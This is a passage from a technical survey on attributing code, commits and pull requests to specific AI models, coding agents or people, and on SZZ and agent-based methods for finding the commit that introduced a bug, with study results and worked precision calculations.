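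Tihanyi and colleagues believe that their classifiers rely on dataflow patterns. They compared programs from three of the models and found an average dataflow similarity of 0.40 within a model and 0.19 between models. Short sequences of words separated the models almost as well, with average similarities of 0.25 within a model and 0.04 between models. The models do differ in dataflow, but the comparison doesn't show that the classifiers use this difference. Mangled code also keeps error messages and the names of outside libraries, because changing them would change what the program does. A model's usual wording for an error could identify it just as well as its dataflow.

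Newer models can be told apart by their code too. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, collected solutions to 257 short Python problems from twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. They removed comments, documentation and type annotations, replaced local names with numbered ones and standardized the formatting. A simple classifier that counts sequences of two to five characters could still tell most pairs of models apart well above chance on problems it hadn't seen in training. Here too, error messages remained in the code, so this experiment doesn't isolate structure either.

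### Prompts, house style and new releases

Every model in these experiments received the same plain request, and some of the resulting differences are easy to remove. In Barkhordar and Thapa's data, GPT-5's solutions average 18 lines and all contain a documentation string, while Grok 4 Fast's average seven lines and only 17% contain one. Always crediting the longer of two solutions to GPT-5 would be right 97.5% of the time. But the prompts for two other sets of problems asked for comments or documentation and for descriptive names, which made the models' styles more alike. A company's instruction file for coding agents can have the same effect, and an automatic formatter removes most differences in layout. Results from a fixed prompt probably overstate how well a classifier would do in a project with a strict house style.

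Asking the models themselves doesn't help. Barkhordar and Thapa showed five models one solution at a time and asked each model whether it had written the solution. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on a model's own code and on other models' code, was between 49% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%. When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, most tended to choose the longer one.

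Models also change much faster than people. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained a classifier on 25 contestants' programs from 2012, and it correctly attributed 96% of the programs the same people submitted in 2014. Barkhordar and Thapa began their experiments in March 2026, and by September two of the models they used were no longer available. A classifier needs samples from each new model, and until it is trained on them it will attribute that model's code to an older one.

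Studies from 2026 are no longer limited to a single programming language. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, collected 91,804 solutions in Python, Java, C and Go from four model families. Their method estimates which part of the encoder's output reflects the task, subtracts it and classifies the remainder. According to Barkhordar and Thapa, it reached an F1 score of about 93% on code without comments. (F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are.) The list of candidate models is still closed, though, and the prompts are still fixed.

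A score of 95% on five models is a poor guide to performance on dozens. *AICD Bench* (2026), by Orel, Azizov and colleagues, contains two million samples from people and 77 models in nine programming languages. One task was to name the model's family, such as Qwen or Gemini, or to recognize human work. The best classifier had an average F1 of 33% across the twelve classes and recognized only 7% of DeepSeek's code. For models that were missing from the training data but belonged to a known family, the average over all the classifiers was below 5%, no better than random guessing on the task as a whole. Orel and colleagues used standard classifiers without trying to get the best possible result, so a better method might do considerably better.

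### Person, model or both

For most unsigned commits, whether a model wrote the code matters more than which model did. Orel and colleagues also tested this kind of detection, training detectors on solutions to algorithmic problems in Python, Java and C++ and then trying them on other kinds of software. The detectors' average F1 was 63% on algorithmic problems in those three languages, but fell to 20% on research code and general-purpose software in the same languages. Across the full test, every trained detector did worse than random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no special training but was told to reason step by step, did better, scoring 62% on a small sample.

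Some human-written programs were misclassified by every detector, but no model-written program was. Orel and colleagues inspected these human programs and found that they differed from the human code in the training data but did not consistently resemble a model's work. An employer who relied on such a detector would therefore risk falsely accusing people whose style is unusual or whose work has little in common with contest problems.

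The shop's delivery function is even harder to attribute because it has several authors. In another task, Orel and colleagues included hybrid code, defined as human code that a model has completed or rewritten. The best classifier recognized 39.1% of it and labeled 58.1% as entirely AI-generated. Most of the mistakes involved human programs that Llama 3.3 had rewritten. That label fairly describes the final wording of those programs, but it leaves out the person who wrote the original. The study's definition of hybrid code doesn't cover the reverse case, in which a person corrects an agent's code, as Oskar did.

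Oskar typed one character, which couldn't be attributed to him by any measure of style. The agent's two lines are much shorter than the programs in the model studies. Combining fragments from the same account wouldn't help if the agent had committed under Oskar's name.

Stylometry is more promising when someone can first narrow the list of candidates. Suppose the shop's records show that its developers used only two agents last year, and that an agent wrote a disputed file of 300 lines. Priya could give both agents similar tasks in the same repository, with the same instructions and model versions, and train a classifier on the results. The list of candidates would then be closed, and the samples would reflect the shop's house style. The classifier's answer would be useful evidence about which agent wrote the file, provided that nobody had edited it heavily or disguised its style. For an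 ordinary unsigned commit of a few lines, the commit message and the pull request may be better evidence than the code.

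## Recognising agents' pull requests and commits without their signatures

Even when an agent changes only two lines of code, it also writes a commit message and often the title and description of a pull request. This text can reveal the agent when the code is too short to analyze and there is no signature. Two sets of experiments from 2026 tested how often it does and got very different results. In one, a program named the agent behind a pull request with a score of 96%. In the other, detectors searched for agents' commits among people's, and even the best detector was wrong about two of every three commits it flagged. Much of the difference comes from which agents the experiments covered and how common agents were in the test data.

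### Which of five agents?

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, January 2026) started with 33,580 pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code from the AIDev dataset. It measured 41 features of each, such as description length, the number of files changed and the density of code comments. An XGBoost classifier used these features to predict which of the five agents had submitted each pull request, with an F1 of 97.2%. That figure is an average weighted by each agent's number of pull requests, and Codex submitted 65% of them. If the agents are weighted equally, the average is about 89%, because the classifier identified only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests.

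The data contained no pull requests by people. A classifier with only five agents to choose from will attribute a person's pull request to one of them, so the 97.2% doesn't support the paper's suggestion that maintainers could use the model to enforce rules on AI use.

The study also left the agents' trailers in the commit messages, which distorted its findings about the agents' habits. The most informative feature was the share of commits with messages longer than one line. The shop's first agent commit would count as one of these, because a trailer follows its single line of text. When *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), a follow-up study in August, removed such marks, the multi-line share fell from 55% to 2% for Copilot and from 84% to 28% for Devin. Codex writes the shortest messages of the five agents, with a median of 35 characters, and the feature was useful for recognizing it because its multi-line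 share is so low. The January paper had wrongly concluded from the feature's usefulness that Codex writes especially detailed commit messages.

### What AgenTag reads and what it removes

AgenTag is the name of the program as well as the paper. It takes four kinds of input from a pull request:

- the title and description
- the commit messages
- the added lines of code
- a set of 41 measurements like those in the first study

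A language model converts each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. AgenTag does the same with the first 4,000 characters of the code.

Before any of this, AgenTag removes the marks agents use to identify themselves, in three tiers. Suppose Claude Code had described the shop's change in a pull request that ended with "Generated with Claude Code", a link to the agent's session and the sentence "Claude also ran the checkout tests". The first tier deletes the "Generated with" line and any trailers. The second deletes the link and any standard text that the vendor inserts. The third deletes the word "Claude" from the last sentence but keeps the rest, since the wording may be typical of the agent. The third tier also deletes some unrelated words, such as "cursor" in a text about databases, so it probably makes agents seem slightly harder to recognize than they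 are.

Ghaleb compared results with and without the marks to see how much they matter. The table shows F1 for a version of AgenTag that uses only the descriptions and commit messages.

| Agent | All marks removed | All marks kept |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 0.983 | 0.992 |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.971 | 0.985 |
| Devin | 0.878 | 0.945 |
| Cursor | 0.739 | 0.832 |
| Claude Code | 0.446 | 0.717 |

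Most agents are nearly as easy to recognize without their signatures. Claude Code is the exception, but its higher score with signatures included is partly circular. Claude Code submits work under the developer's account, so the AIDev dataset could identify its pull requests only by their trailers. A classifier that reads those trailers is therefore using the same text that determined the labels.

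With the 41 measurements added, AgenTag's weighted F1 was 0.96 and its macro F1, which counts every agent equally, was 0.84. Adding the code itself did not improve F1 on a sample balanced more evenly across agents, where it was 0.890 with the text alone, 0.909 with the text and measurements, and 0.907 with all three. Ghaleb also tried four ways of representing the code on its own, and the best F1 was 0.59.

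This seems at odds with the experiments in which classifiers named the model behind a whole program from its code, but in those experiments every model solved the same tasks from the same prompt. In AIDev, the agents worked on different projects and often edited existing code, whose style they may have copied. The model behind an agent can also vary. Cursor, for instance, lets users choose among models from several companies, so the code may vary with the model while the layout of the pull request stays the same.

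### An agent that AgenTag has never seen

The first classifier assigned every pull request to one of its five agents, but AgenTag can also classify a pull request as coming from no known agent. A small neural network maps each pull request to a point in a 128-dimensional space. It is trained to place pull requests from the same agent close together and those from different agents far apart. The average position of an agent's pull requests represents that agent. AgenTag assigns a new pull request to the agent with the nearest average, or to no known agent if all the averages are too far away. To add a newly released agent, a user needs only enough examples to calculate its average position.

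Ghaleb tested this by treating each of the five agents in turn as new and training on the other four. The distances separated the new agent's pull requests from those of the known agents with an average AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.76 without the trained network. With ten examples of the new agent, macro F1 across all five was 0.67. Ghaleb concludes that the method is good enough for "triage rather than adjudication", meaning it can be used to select pull requests for a closer look but not to decide who wrote them.

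This test also included no pull requests from people. A pull request that doesn't resemble any known agent's might come from a new agent or from a person, and a maintainer can't tell which from the distance alone.

### Agent or human?

To train AgenTag to distinguish agents' pull requests from people's, Ghaleb added about 6,400 pull requests that AIDev labels as human and used equal numbers from each group. F1 was 0.89 with all four inputs, 0.85 with only the title and description, and 0.65 with only the code.

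Some of this could reflect differences between projects, because the human pull requests came from more popular repositories. Ghaleb therefore repeated the test of titles and descriptions with the 810 repositories that had both kinds of pull request, testing only on repositories not used for training. F1 fell to 0.81, so most of the signal doesn't depend on the choice of projects.

Of the 6,618 pull requests labelled human, 334 (5.0%) contained an explicit sign of an agent, such as a trailer naming the tool or a link to an agent's session. The true share is probably higher, since this count covers only pull requests that disclosed an agent's involvement. These signs were never part of AgenTag's input, but it tended to give high scores to the pull requests that contained them. Of the 87 pull requests labelled human that it gave a probability above 0.9 of being an agent's, 39% contained such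 a sign. This is good evidence that AgenTag detects something real about how agents write.

### Commits from 1,226 repositories

Horikawa and colleagues tried the harder task of identifying individual commits by agents, using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established GitHub repositories. The data they used to test detectors runs from June 2025 to August 2026 and has signed commits from Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's agent Jules. They counted commits without a recognized mark as human. Before training, they deleted lines that credited an agent and replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They always tested on repositories that were not in the detector's training data.

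One detector was an XGBoost classifier that used 32 measurements of each commit's message and changes. Another used TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in a text and the rarer it is in other texts. The table shows their results on 2.7 million commits, of which agents had signed 5.9%.

| Detector | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, 32 measurements | 0.792 | 18.4% | 47.3% |
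| TF-IDF, message and code | 0.859 | 33.2% | 49.7% |
| TF-IDF, message only | 0.859 | 32.0% | 53.4% |
| TF-IDF, code only | 0.716 | 14.6% | 38.8% |

Despite its AUC of 0.859, TF-IDF with message and code missed half of the agents' commits, and two thirds of the commits it flagged were labeled human. On a smaller sample, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a much larger model, had an AUC of 0.802 after seeing 16 labeled examples, about the same as the two methods in the table.

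As with AgenTag, most of the signal is in the text. Adding the code to the messages left the AUC unchanged.

### Long messages and large changes

Much of the signal the detectors pick up is length. In a typical repository, the median commit message from Claude Code has 73 words, while the median human message has 10. Horikawa and colleagues built a detector that used only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed. Its AUC was 0.789, close to the full XGBoost detector's 0.792.

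To control for length, they then paired each agent commit with a human one from the same repository, programming language and month, with a message and a change of roughly the same size. For Claude Code, the XGBoost detector's AUC fell from 0.786 to 0.543, barely better than guessing, and the TF-IDF detector's fell from 0.860 to 0.600. Copilot's commits remained easier to recognize, with an AUC of 0.692 for XGBoost and 0.737 for TF-IDF.

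Length is a real clue, so the paired test is stricter than ordinary use, but it suggests who is likely to be wrongly flagged. The shop's agent wrote a five-word message for a two-line change, which looks like a person's work by these measures. If Priya carefully explains a large change in 70 words, her commit looks like Claude Code's. People's messages have also become longer since 2020. When Horikawa and colleagues trained and tested a detector on human commits from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent ones, the AUC rose from 0.792 to 0.841. Studies that use old code as their human sample will therefore make detection look easier than it now is.

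### Where the two studies agree

| | AgenTag | Horikawa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the detector judges | A whole pull request | A single commit |
| Text available | Title, description and all commit messages | One commit message |
| Agents' share of the test data | Half | 5.9% |
| Most common agent | Codex, 65% of agents' pull requests | Claude Code, 83% of agents' commits |
| Main result for agent or human | F1 of 0.89 | AUC of 0.859, precision of 33.2% |

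Several of these differences make AgenTag's task easier. A pull request contains more text than a commit. Claude Code, the hardest agent for AgenTag to identify, makes up only 1.4% of the agents' pull requests in AIDev but dominates the commit data. Codex is missing from the commit data because its commits have no mark that Horikawa and colleagues could have used to identify them.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a signature. In AIDev, 97% of Copilot's pull requests begin with a commit called "Initial plan". Ghaleb considers this a habit and leaves it in. Horikawa and colleagues consider it a leftover signature and remove it from the TF-IDF detector's input, along with all co-author trailers. With both left in, the detector's AUC for Copilot on the paired commits would have been 0.907 instead of 0.737. Some of AgenTag's success with Copilot may therefore depend on a phrase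 that GitHub could change.

Horikawa and colleagues also tested their detectors on equal numbers of agent and human commits, where the best weighted F1 was 0.780. They compare this with AgenTag, which scored a similar 0.769 on the same measure when it read only commit messages. On the full test set, the TF-IDF detector's weighted F1 reached 0.919 even though two thirds of its flags were wrong, because human commits dominate that average and the detector gets most of them right.

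### From 33% precision to 89%

Precision depends on recall, the base rate and the false-positive rate, which is the share of human commits that the detector wrongly flags.

```
                             recall × base rate
precision = ----------------------------------------------------------
            recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)
```

At a base rate of 5.9%, agents wrote 590 of 10,000 commits and people wrote 9,410. With a recall of 49.7%, the TF-IDF detector catches about 293 of the agents' commits and misses 297. Its precision is 33.2%, meaning that about a third of the commits it flags are by agents, so it flags about 883 in total, including 590 by people.

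| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By agents | 293 | 297 | 590 |
| By people | 590 | 8,820 | 9,410 |
| Total | 883 | 9,117 | 10,000 |

The false-positive rate is 590 out of 9,410, or 6.27%. Because there are 16 times as many human commits as agent commits, even this small fraction of human commits outnumbers half of the agent commits.

If agents wrote half of the 10,000 commits and the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would catch 2,485 of the agents' 5,000 commits and wrongly flag about 314 of the people's 5,000. Its precision would be 2,485 out of 2,799, or 89%. If agents wrote only 1% of the commits, precision would be 7%. A flag is more likely to be right than wrong only when agents write at least 11% of the commits.

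The other way to raise precision is to lower the false-positive rate. *From Tokens to Files* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that reads only code. It uses two versions of a language model, one trained on human files and one on machine-written files, and compares how well each predicts every token. With the threshold set to flag 1% of human files by mistake, it caught 48% of files that contained any AI-written code. It wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of human files from before 2022. At a base rate of 5.9%, a recall of 48% and a false-positive rate of 1% would give a precision of 75%.

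Code may therefore contain more evidence than the commit and pull request studies found. But Xu and colleagues generated the AI code themselves, and their detector worked best on files a model had written from scratch. It did much worse when a model had only filled gaps in a human-written file, which is closer to what agents do in a shared repository. Nobody has yet shown the same error rates on real agent commits.

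The 33% precision is also uncertain, because the "human" commits are those without a recognized mark. Suppose 300 of these 9,410 commits were unsigned agent work and the detector flagged half of them. Then 150 of its 590 apparent mistakes would be correct, and its real precision would be 50%. The true number of unsigned agent commits is unknown. Recall is uncertain too, because the detector was trained on agent work whose signatures the researchers had removed. A developer who switches off the signature may also rewrite the message, which would make the commit harder to detect.

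### New agents and later months

A detector in daily use will encounter agents that were not in its training data. Horikawa and colleagues simulated this by removing one agent from the training data, along with every repository it had worked in. When they removed Claude Code, the AUC for its commits was 0.702 with XGBoost and 0.524 with TF-IDF. For Copilot, the figures were 0.706 and 0.630. TF-IDF, the better method for known agents, had mostly learned their vocabulary. The three smaller agents seemed easier to recognise, with an AUC of at least 0.893 with XGBoost, but they had few commits.

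The threshold transferred even less well than the ranking. At the threshold that worked best for the known agents, XGBoost caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. These detectors had to tell a new agent from people, so their results don't contradict AgenTag's AUC of 0.84 for telling unseen agents from known ones.

Detectors' accuracy also changes over time. Horikawa and colleagues trained a detector on commits from June 2025 and didn't retrain it. Its AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August. An outdated detector wouldn't recover without retraining, so something about Copilot's commits must have changed and then changed back. The likely cause is the text that Copilot's pull requests leave in commit messages when a project squashes them. In February 2026, 26.3% of Copilot's messages contained the "Initial plan" line. The share fell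 to 8.8% by April but later recovered.

For Claude Code, the same detector's AUC stayed between 0.67 and 0.78. Its precision rose from 2.8% to 32%, but Claude Code's share of the commits also grew from 0.3% to 10.8% over the same period, which would raise precision even if the detector were no better at recognising them. The detector never caught more than 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any month. Training on more recent commits helped with Claude Code but not with Copilot.

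This instability is a problem for measurement as well. A detector that is unreliable on single commits could still estimate the agents' total share, provided that its error rates were known and constant:

```
agents' share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)
              = (0.0883 − 0.0627) / (0.497 − 0.0627)
              = 0.059
```

This gives the correct 5.9% for the 10,000 commits above. But if the false-positive rate rises unnoticed by one percentage point, the formula gives 8.1%, even though agents have written no more than before. Such a rise is quite plausible, because people's commit messages are getting longer and the detectors are more likely to attribute commits with longer messages to agents.

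### The open-tv pull request

Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute in open-tv, an open-source media player. A contributor submitted a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. None of the commits had an agent signature. The contributor said AI tools had provided only autocompletion, and the public evidence doesn't show who was right.

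At the error rates above, a detector flags 49.7% of agents' commits and 6.27% of people's, so an agent's commit is about eight times as likely to be flagged. If the maintainer already thought there was a 50% chance that an agent wrote the commit, a flag would raise that to 89%. The calculation is the same as for a repository where agents write half of the commits, with the maintainer's suspicion in place of the base rate.

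But the calculation assumes that the flag is new evidence, and here it mostly wouldn't be. The maintainer presumably became suspicious because the change was so large, and size is one of the main things the detector measures, so counting both would count the same fact twice. The paired test is a better guide to what a detector adds once size is taken into account, and for Claude Code the detector added very little.

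Even a perfect detector of model-written code might not disprove the contributor's account, because models also write autocompletions. Someone who accepts thousands of short suggestions can end up with a file that a model mostly wrote. The two sides disagreed about how much the contributor had directed and understood the work, and style is poor evidence of that.

Maintainers nevertheless make such judgments often, and rarely with proof. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests whose title or label called them "slop" or something similar. They found 1,786, nearly all flagged by maintainers. Only 13.9% of the contributors had disclosed from the start that they used AI. Maintainers cited an explicit AI signature in only seven cases. In 117, the only reason they gave was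 that the work looked AI-generated, and in 439 they gave no reason.

Only 4.1% of the contributors protested. This is weak evidence that most of the maintainers' judgments were right, because a newcomer who is falsely accused may leave without protesting. Raskin and colleagues acknowledge that maintainers may have mistaken some beginners' poor work for a machine's.

Kernel developers know this difficulty. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the Linux kernel's documentation, started an online discussion about machine-generated patches. One participant wrote that it is hard to call out AI use when somebody denies it, because "you don't want it to turn into a witch trial".

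Maintainers often don't need to accuse a contributor of using AI. A maintainer can decline 8,770 lines across 95 files because nobody has time to review them, whoever wrote them. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 239 software practitioners in which AI authorship alone was not a reason for automatic rejection. Respondents cared more about whether the change was limited in scope, whether someone had tested it properly, and whether the contributor would answer questions and look after the code later. These are stated preferences, and reviewers may be less even-handed in practice. But a maintainer can check all three criteria by looking at the pull request and talking to the contributor. Corbet describes a newcomer who submitted a pile of machine-generated documentation and didn't reply when a few reviewers asked sharp questions.

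### Which commits to review first

A detector that is too weak to support accusations can still help reviewers choose which commits to check. Horikawa and colleagues calculated that if someone reviewed only the 1% of commits with the highest XGBoost scores, they would read 100 out of 10,000 and find about 32 by agents, compared with about six in a random selection of 100. This is a quick way to find examples, but it would miss nearly 95% of the agents' commits.

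The ranking's usefulness depends on what the reviewer is looking for. If the shop is worried about defects, authorship is at best an indirect guide, and Priya could rank changes directly by signs of risk. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) tested predictions that used only what is known when someone submits a pull request. These were good enough to help sort pull requests by how likely a project was to accept them, but not to automate the decision to accept. They were less good at predicting how much work a review would take. The prediction errors were similar for agents and people, so this kind of sorting doesn't require knowing who wrote the code.

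A project that requires contributors to disclose AI use has a better reason to rank commits by likely authorship, because it could use the scores to decide whom to ask. About two in three of the people it contacted would have no recognized agent involvement to disclose, so the question would have to be neutral. Contributors who explain their changes at length would be asked more often than others, and anyone who wanted to avoid the question could tell their agent to write short commit messages.

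## Tracing a bug to the commit that introduced it

A team that has just fixed a bug often wants to know which earlier commit introduced it and who made that commit. The standard method is SZZ, which Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller published in 2005. Researchers use it to study when and how bugs get into software and who introduces them, so its mistakes also affect comparisons of agents with people.

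SZZ has four steps:

1. Find the commit that fixed the bug, usually by matching commit messages to bug reports.
2. List the lines that the fix deleted or changed.
3. Run blame on those lines as they stood just before the fix. Each commit that blame names is a candidate.
4. Discard candidates that can't be responsible, such as commits newer than the bug report.

The method assumes that a fix removes the lines that caused the bug. Often it doesn't.

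### One bug, three fixes

Suppose the shop starts comparing prices from several couriers. Priya writes a function that returns the lowest price. The checkout already sorts the prices, so her function simply takes the first one:

```
# courier.py
def cheapest(prices):
  return prices[0]

# checkout.py
prices = sorted(get_prices(order))
fee = cheapest(prices)
```

An agent later reformats `courier.py`, indenting the return line by four spaces instead of two. Then a second agent speeds up the checkout by asking all the couriers at once. Its new line, `prices = get_prices_fast(order)`, lists the prices in the order in which they arrive, so customers now pay whatever the fastest courier charges. Oskar could fix this in at least three ways:

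| Oskar's fix | Existing line it changes | Commit that SZZ names |
|---|---|---|
| Replace `prices[0]` with `min(prices)` | The return line in `courier.py` | The first agent's reformatting |
| Add `prices = sorted(prices)` above the return line | None | None |
| Sort the prices in the checkout again | The first line in `checkout.py` | The second agent's change |

All three fixes work, but SZZ finds the commit that broke the checkout only if Oskar repairs the line that the second agent changed. With the first fix, a version of SZZ that ignores formatting would also pick the wrong commit, because it would skip the first agent's change and trace the bug to Priya, whose function worked when she wrote it.

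Both problems are common in real projects. Linux kernel developers label their fixes with a "Fixes:" line that names the commit that introduced the bug. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, collected 76,046 of these fixes. About 17% only added lines, which leaves SZZ nothing to trace. More than 13% of the bug-introducing commits changed none of the files that the fix changed. One of these commits changed a constant that several files shared without adding the unit conversion that one of those files needed, much like the change to cents in the shop's checkout.

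Following the repaired lines further back doesn't help much. When Lyu, Kang and colleagues traced every earlier change to those lines, they found the right commit in only 18% of the cases that SZZ had missed despite having lines to trace.

### Filtering and ranking the candidates

Most refinements of SZZ try to remove false candidates. In *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021), Rosa, Pascarella and colleagues compared these methods. They searched 19.6 million commits for fixes where the developer had identified, in the commit message, which commit introduced the bug. They checked the results by hand, which left 1,930 fixes, and tested the methods on the 1,115 in eight common programming languages.

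| Method | Difference from the original | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | None | 39% | 69% |
| AG-SZZ | Ignores comments, blank lines and formatting | 45% | 60% |
| MA-SZZ | Also ignores merges and changes to file properties | 36% | 64% |
| RA-SZZ (80 Java fixes only) | Also ignores refactorings, which restructure code without changing what it does | 35% | 45% |
| L-SZZ | Keeps only the candidate that changed the most lines | 52% | 45% |
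| R-SZZ | Keeps only the most recent candidate | 66% | 57% |

The crude rule of picking the most recent candidate raised precision in identifying bug-introducing commits far more than the careful filters did. The methods differed less on the Linux fixes, where all six that Lyu, Kang and colleagues tested had precision and recall between 40% and 60%.

Filters can also remove the commit that introduced the bug. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM4SZZ* that many Linux fixes concern only comments or configuration. AG-SZZ ignores such changes, so it misses bugs that the original method finds.

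Another approach is to rank the deleted lines by how likely they are to have caused the bug, and to trace only the top ones. Neural-SZZ ranks them with a neural network, using the meaning of each line and the relationships between lines. On Java fixes from GitHub, it had a precision of 56% and a recall of 49%. *Confident Learning-based Network for Detecting Bug-Inducing Commits on SZZ with Noisy Labels* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also tries to remove wrong labels from the training data, and reports a recall of 83% when its method may pick only one line. Ranking doesn't help when a fix deletes no lines.

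### Letting a language model search

LLM4SZZ uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to read the fix and its commit message, summarize the cause of the bug and pick out the faulty statements, which may include lines that the fix didn't change. Blame then identifies candidate commits, and the model judges whether the bug was absent before each one and present after it. LLM4SZZ relies on these judgments only if the model can first tell the buggy version of the code from the fixed one. Otherwise, the model ranks the suspicious lines, and LLM4SZZ chooses the most recent commit behind the top-ranked lines.

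*AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, April 2026) replaced this fixed procedure with an agent that has five search tools and up to 15 turns to use them. The agent normally starts with blame, but it can also search the whole history for a phrase or follow one function through time. In one Linux case, the fix changed a device driver, and the agent traced the bug to a four-year-old rewrite of a shared library. Across all the test data, AgentSZZ found 64% of the introducing commits for fixes that only add lines, compared with 41% for LLM4SZZ. When the introducing commit was not in the history of any file the fix changed, AgentSZZ found 37%, compared with 14% for LLM4SZZ.

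In *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, Risse and Böhme (2026) started with an agent that used blame, then searched older versions step by step. They found that it worked at least as well without either. Their simplified version, Simple-SZZ-Agent, collects every earlier commit to the files that the fix changed, sometimes more than a thousand, and lets the agent search them as text. The agent looks for commits that contain short phrases from the fix, with a median length of 21 characters. For example, one fix added three lines to check for a missing value and deleted nothing. The agent searched for the name of the function involved and found the commit that had introduced it.

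| Method | Language model | Linux precision and recall | Apache precision and recall | Cost per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | None | 45%, 58% | 25%, 44% | None |
| LLM4SZZ | GPT-4o-mini | 63%, 55% | 61%, 40% | $0.003 |
| AgentSZZ | GPT-5-mini | 79%, 71% | 72%, 45% | $0.009 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5 | 82%, 81% | 70%, 60% | $0.38 |

The first three rows use 1,500 Linux fixes and 241 fixes from Apache Software Foundation projects. The last row uses 200 Linux fixes and 243 Apache ones, and Risse and Böhme averaged their scores differently, so small differences between the last two rows mean little. The $0.38 comes from a separate test on 100 newer Linux fixes. In that test, a cheaper model cut the cost to $0.04, with 80% precision and 78% recall.

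Better language models explain little of the progress. When Risse and Böhme ran LLM4SZZ with Claude Opus 4.5 instead of GPT-4o-mini, its F1 on Linux rose only from 64% to 65%. The agents did better because they could look beyond the commits that git blame returns. Memorization doesn't explain their scores either, since Risse and Böhme's first agent scored slightly higher on Linux fixes published after Claude Opus 4.5's training data ends than on older ones.

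### An agent without a method

In *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (October 2026), Kondo, Kondo and colleagues gave Claude Code a repository, the fix and a short request to find the commit that introduced the bug, with no instructions on how to search. They cut the history off at the fix and removed clues from the fix's commit message. Removing the clues mattered because all 79 messages in their test named the commit that introduced the bug, and 32 gave further hints, such as its date or author. The table shows results for the same 79 Java fixes from Rosa and colleagues' data. Every method that uses a language model ran on Claude Sonnet 5, which makes this the fairest comparison so far.

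| Method | Precision | Recall | Cost per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 28% | 66% | None |
| R-SZZ | 54% | 47% | None |
| LLM4SZZ | 62% | 59% | $0.09 |
| AgentSZZ | 73% | 64% | $0.14 |
| Simple-SZZ-Agent | 70% | 70% | $0.27 |
| Claude Code without instructions | 77% | 78% | $0.17 |

In 80% of its runs, Claude Code looked through the commit history, then opened individual commits that seemed relevant. Only 24 of its 1,808 Git commands were `git blame`. The other methods often failed because their designers had narrowed the search too far. Claude Code solved 15 cases that LLM4SZZ missed, and in 11 of them LLM4SZZ's candidates did not include the right commit. AgentSZZ could search more widely but sometimes stopped at the first plausible commit that `git blame` returned.

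Lyu, Shi and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about unguided agents after testing a general-purpose agent with free use of the command line. It found at most 16% of the bug-introducing commits in any dataset. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than Claude Sonnet 5, so specialized tools may help weaker models but limit stronger ones.

An agent that reads commit messages could also be misled by a false one. Kondo and colleagues didn't test false messages, but they repeated the experiment with every message removed. F1 fell only from 77% to 75%, a difference that could be due to chance, while the cost rose by a fifth. An investigator who distrusts a repository's messages can therefore delete them from a copy and still expect a useful search.

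### Bugs planted in artificial histories

In a real project, it's hard to tell why a method failed, because one case may combine reformatting, a merge and a fix that only adds lines. For *SZZBench*, Higo, Kondo and colleagues (2026) therefore built 279 small repositories, planted bugs in them, and used them to test four existing tools in nine configurations. None of the tools uses a language model.

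PyDriller, a widely used tool, identified the right commit in 161 repositories. A rule that always names the second commit was right in 160, because artificial histories are short and the second commit often introduces the bug. Only 97 repositories were on both lists, so PyDriller solved 64 that the rule got wrong. The similar totals therefore don't mean that PyDriller is no better than guessing, but they do show that a total score reveals little about a method.

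Seventeen of the repositories contain bugs caused by someone omitting or deleting something, and no configuration solved any of them. In 14 of the 17, the fix only adds code, and none of the tools named any commit.

Tracing single words and symbols succeeded in 31 repositories where the same method applied to whole lines failed, but it failed in 23 where tracing lines succeeded. It handled reformatting well, but it failed on a fix that changed `return locked` to `return !locked`. That fix only adds an exclamation mark, so it leaves no earlier symbol to trace.

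With a newer version of a supporting library, three of the methods gave different results for a few repositories, without warning. Anyone using a trace as evidence should record the exact versions and settings so that others can repeat it.

### Are the developers' labels right?

Artificial histories can't show how accurate a method is in practice, so researchers rely on developers' own statements about which commit introduced a bug. These statements are sometimes wrong. Lyu, Kang and colleagues checked a random sample of 383 Linux fixes by hand and judged that about 81% of the statements clearly pointed to the cause. Most of the others pointed to a partial cause, or the checkers didn't know the kernel well enough to judge them.

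Kondo and colleagues examined the 22 cases in which Claude Code disagreed with the label at least once. Claude Code was wrong in six and the label was wrong in seven. In one of those seven, the bug was in an app's Android code, but the developer had named a commit that affected only the iPhone version. In the other nine cases, the label was ambiguous or incomplete. So at least 16 of the 79 labels were doubtful. There may be more, because the researchers looked less closely at cases where Claude Code agreed with the label.

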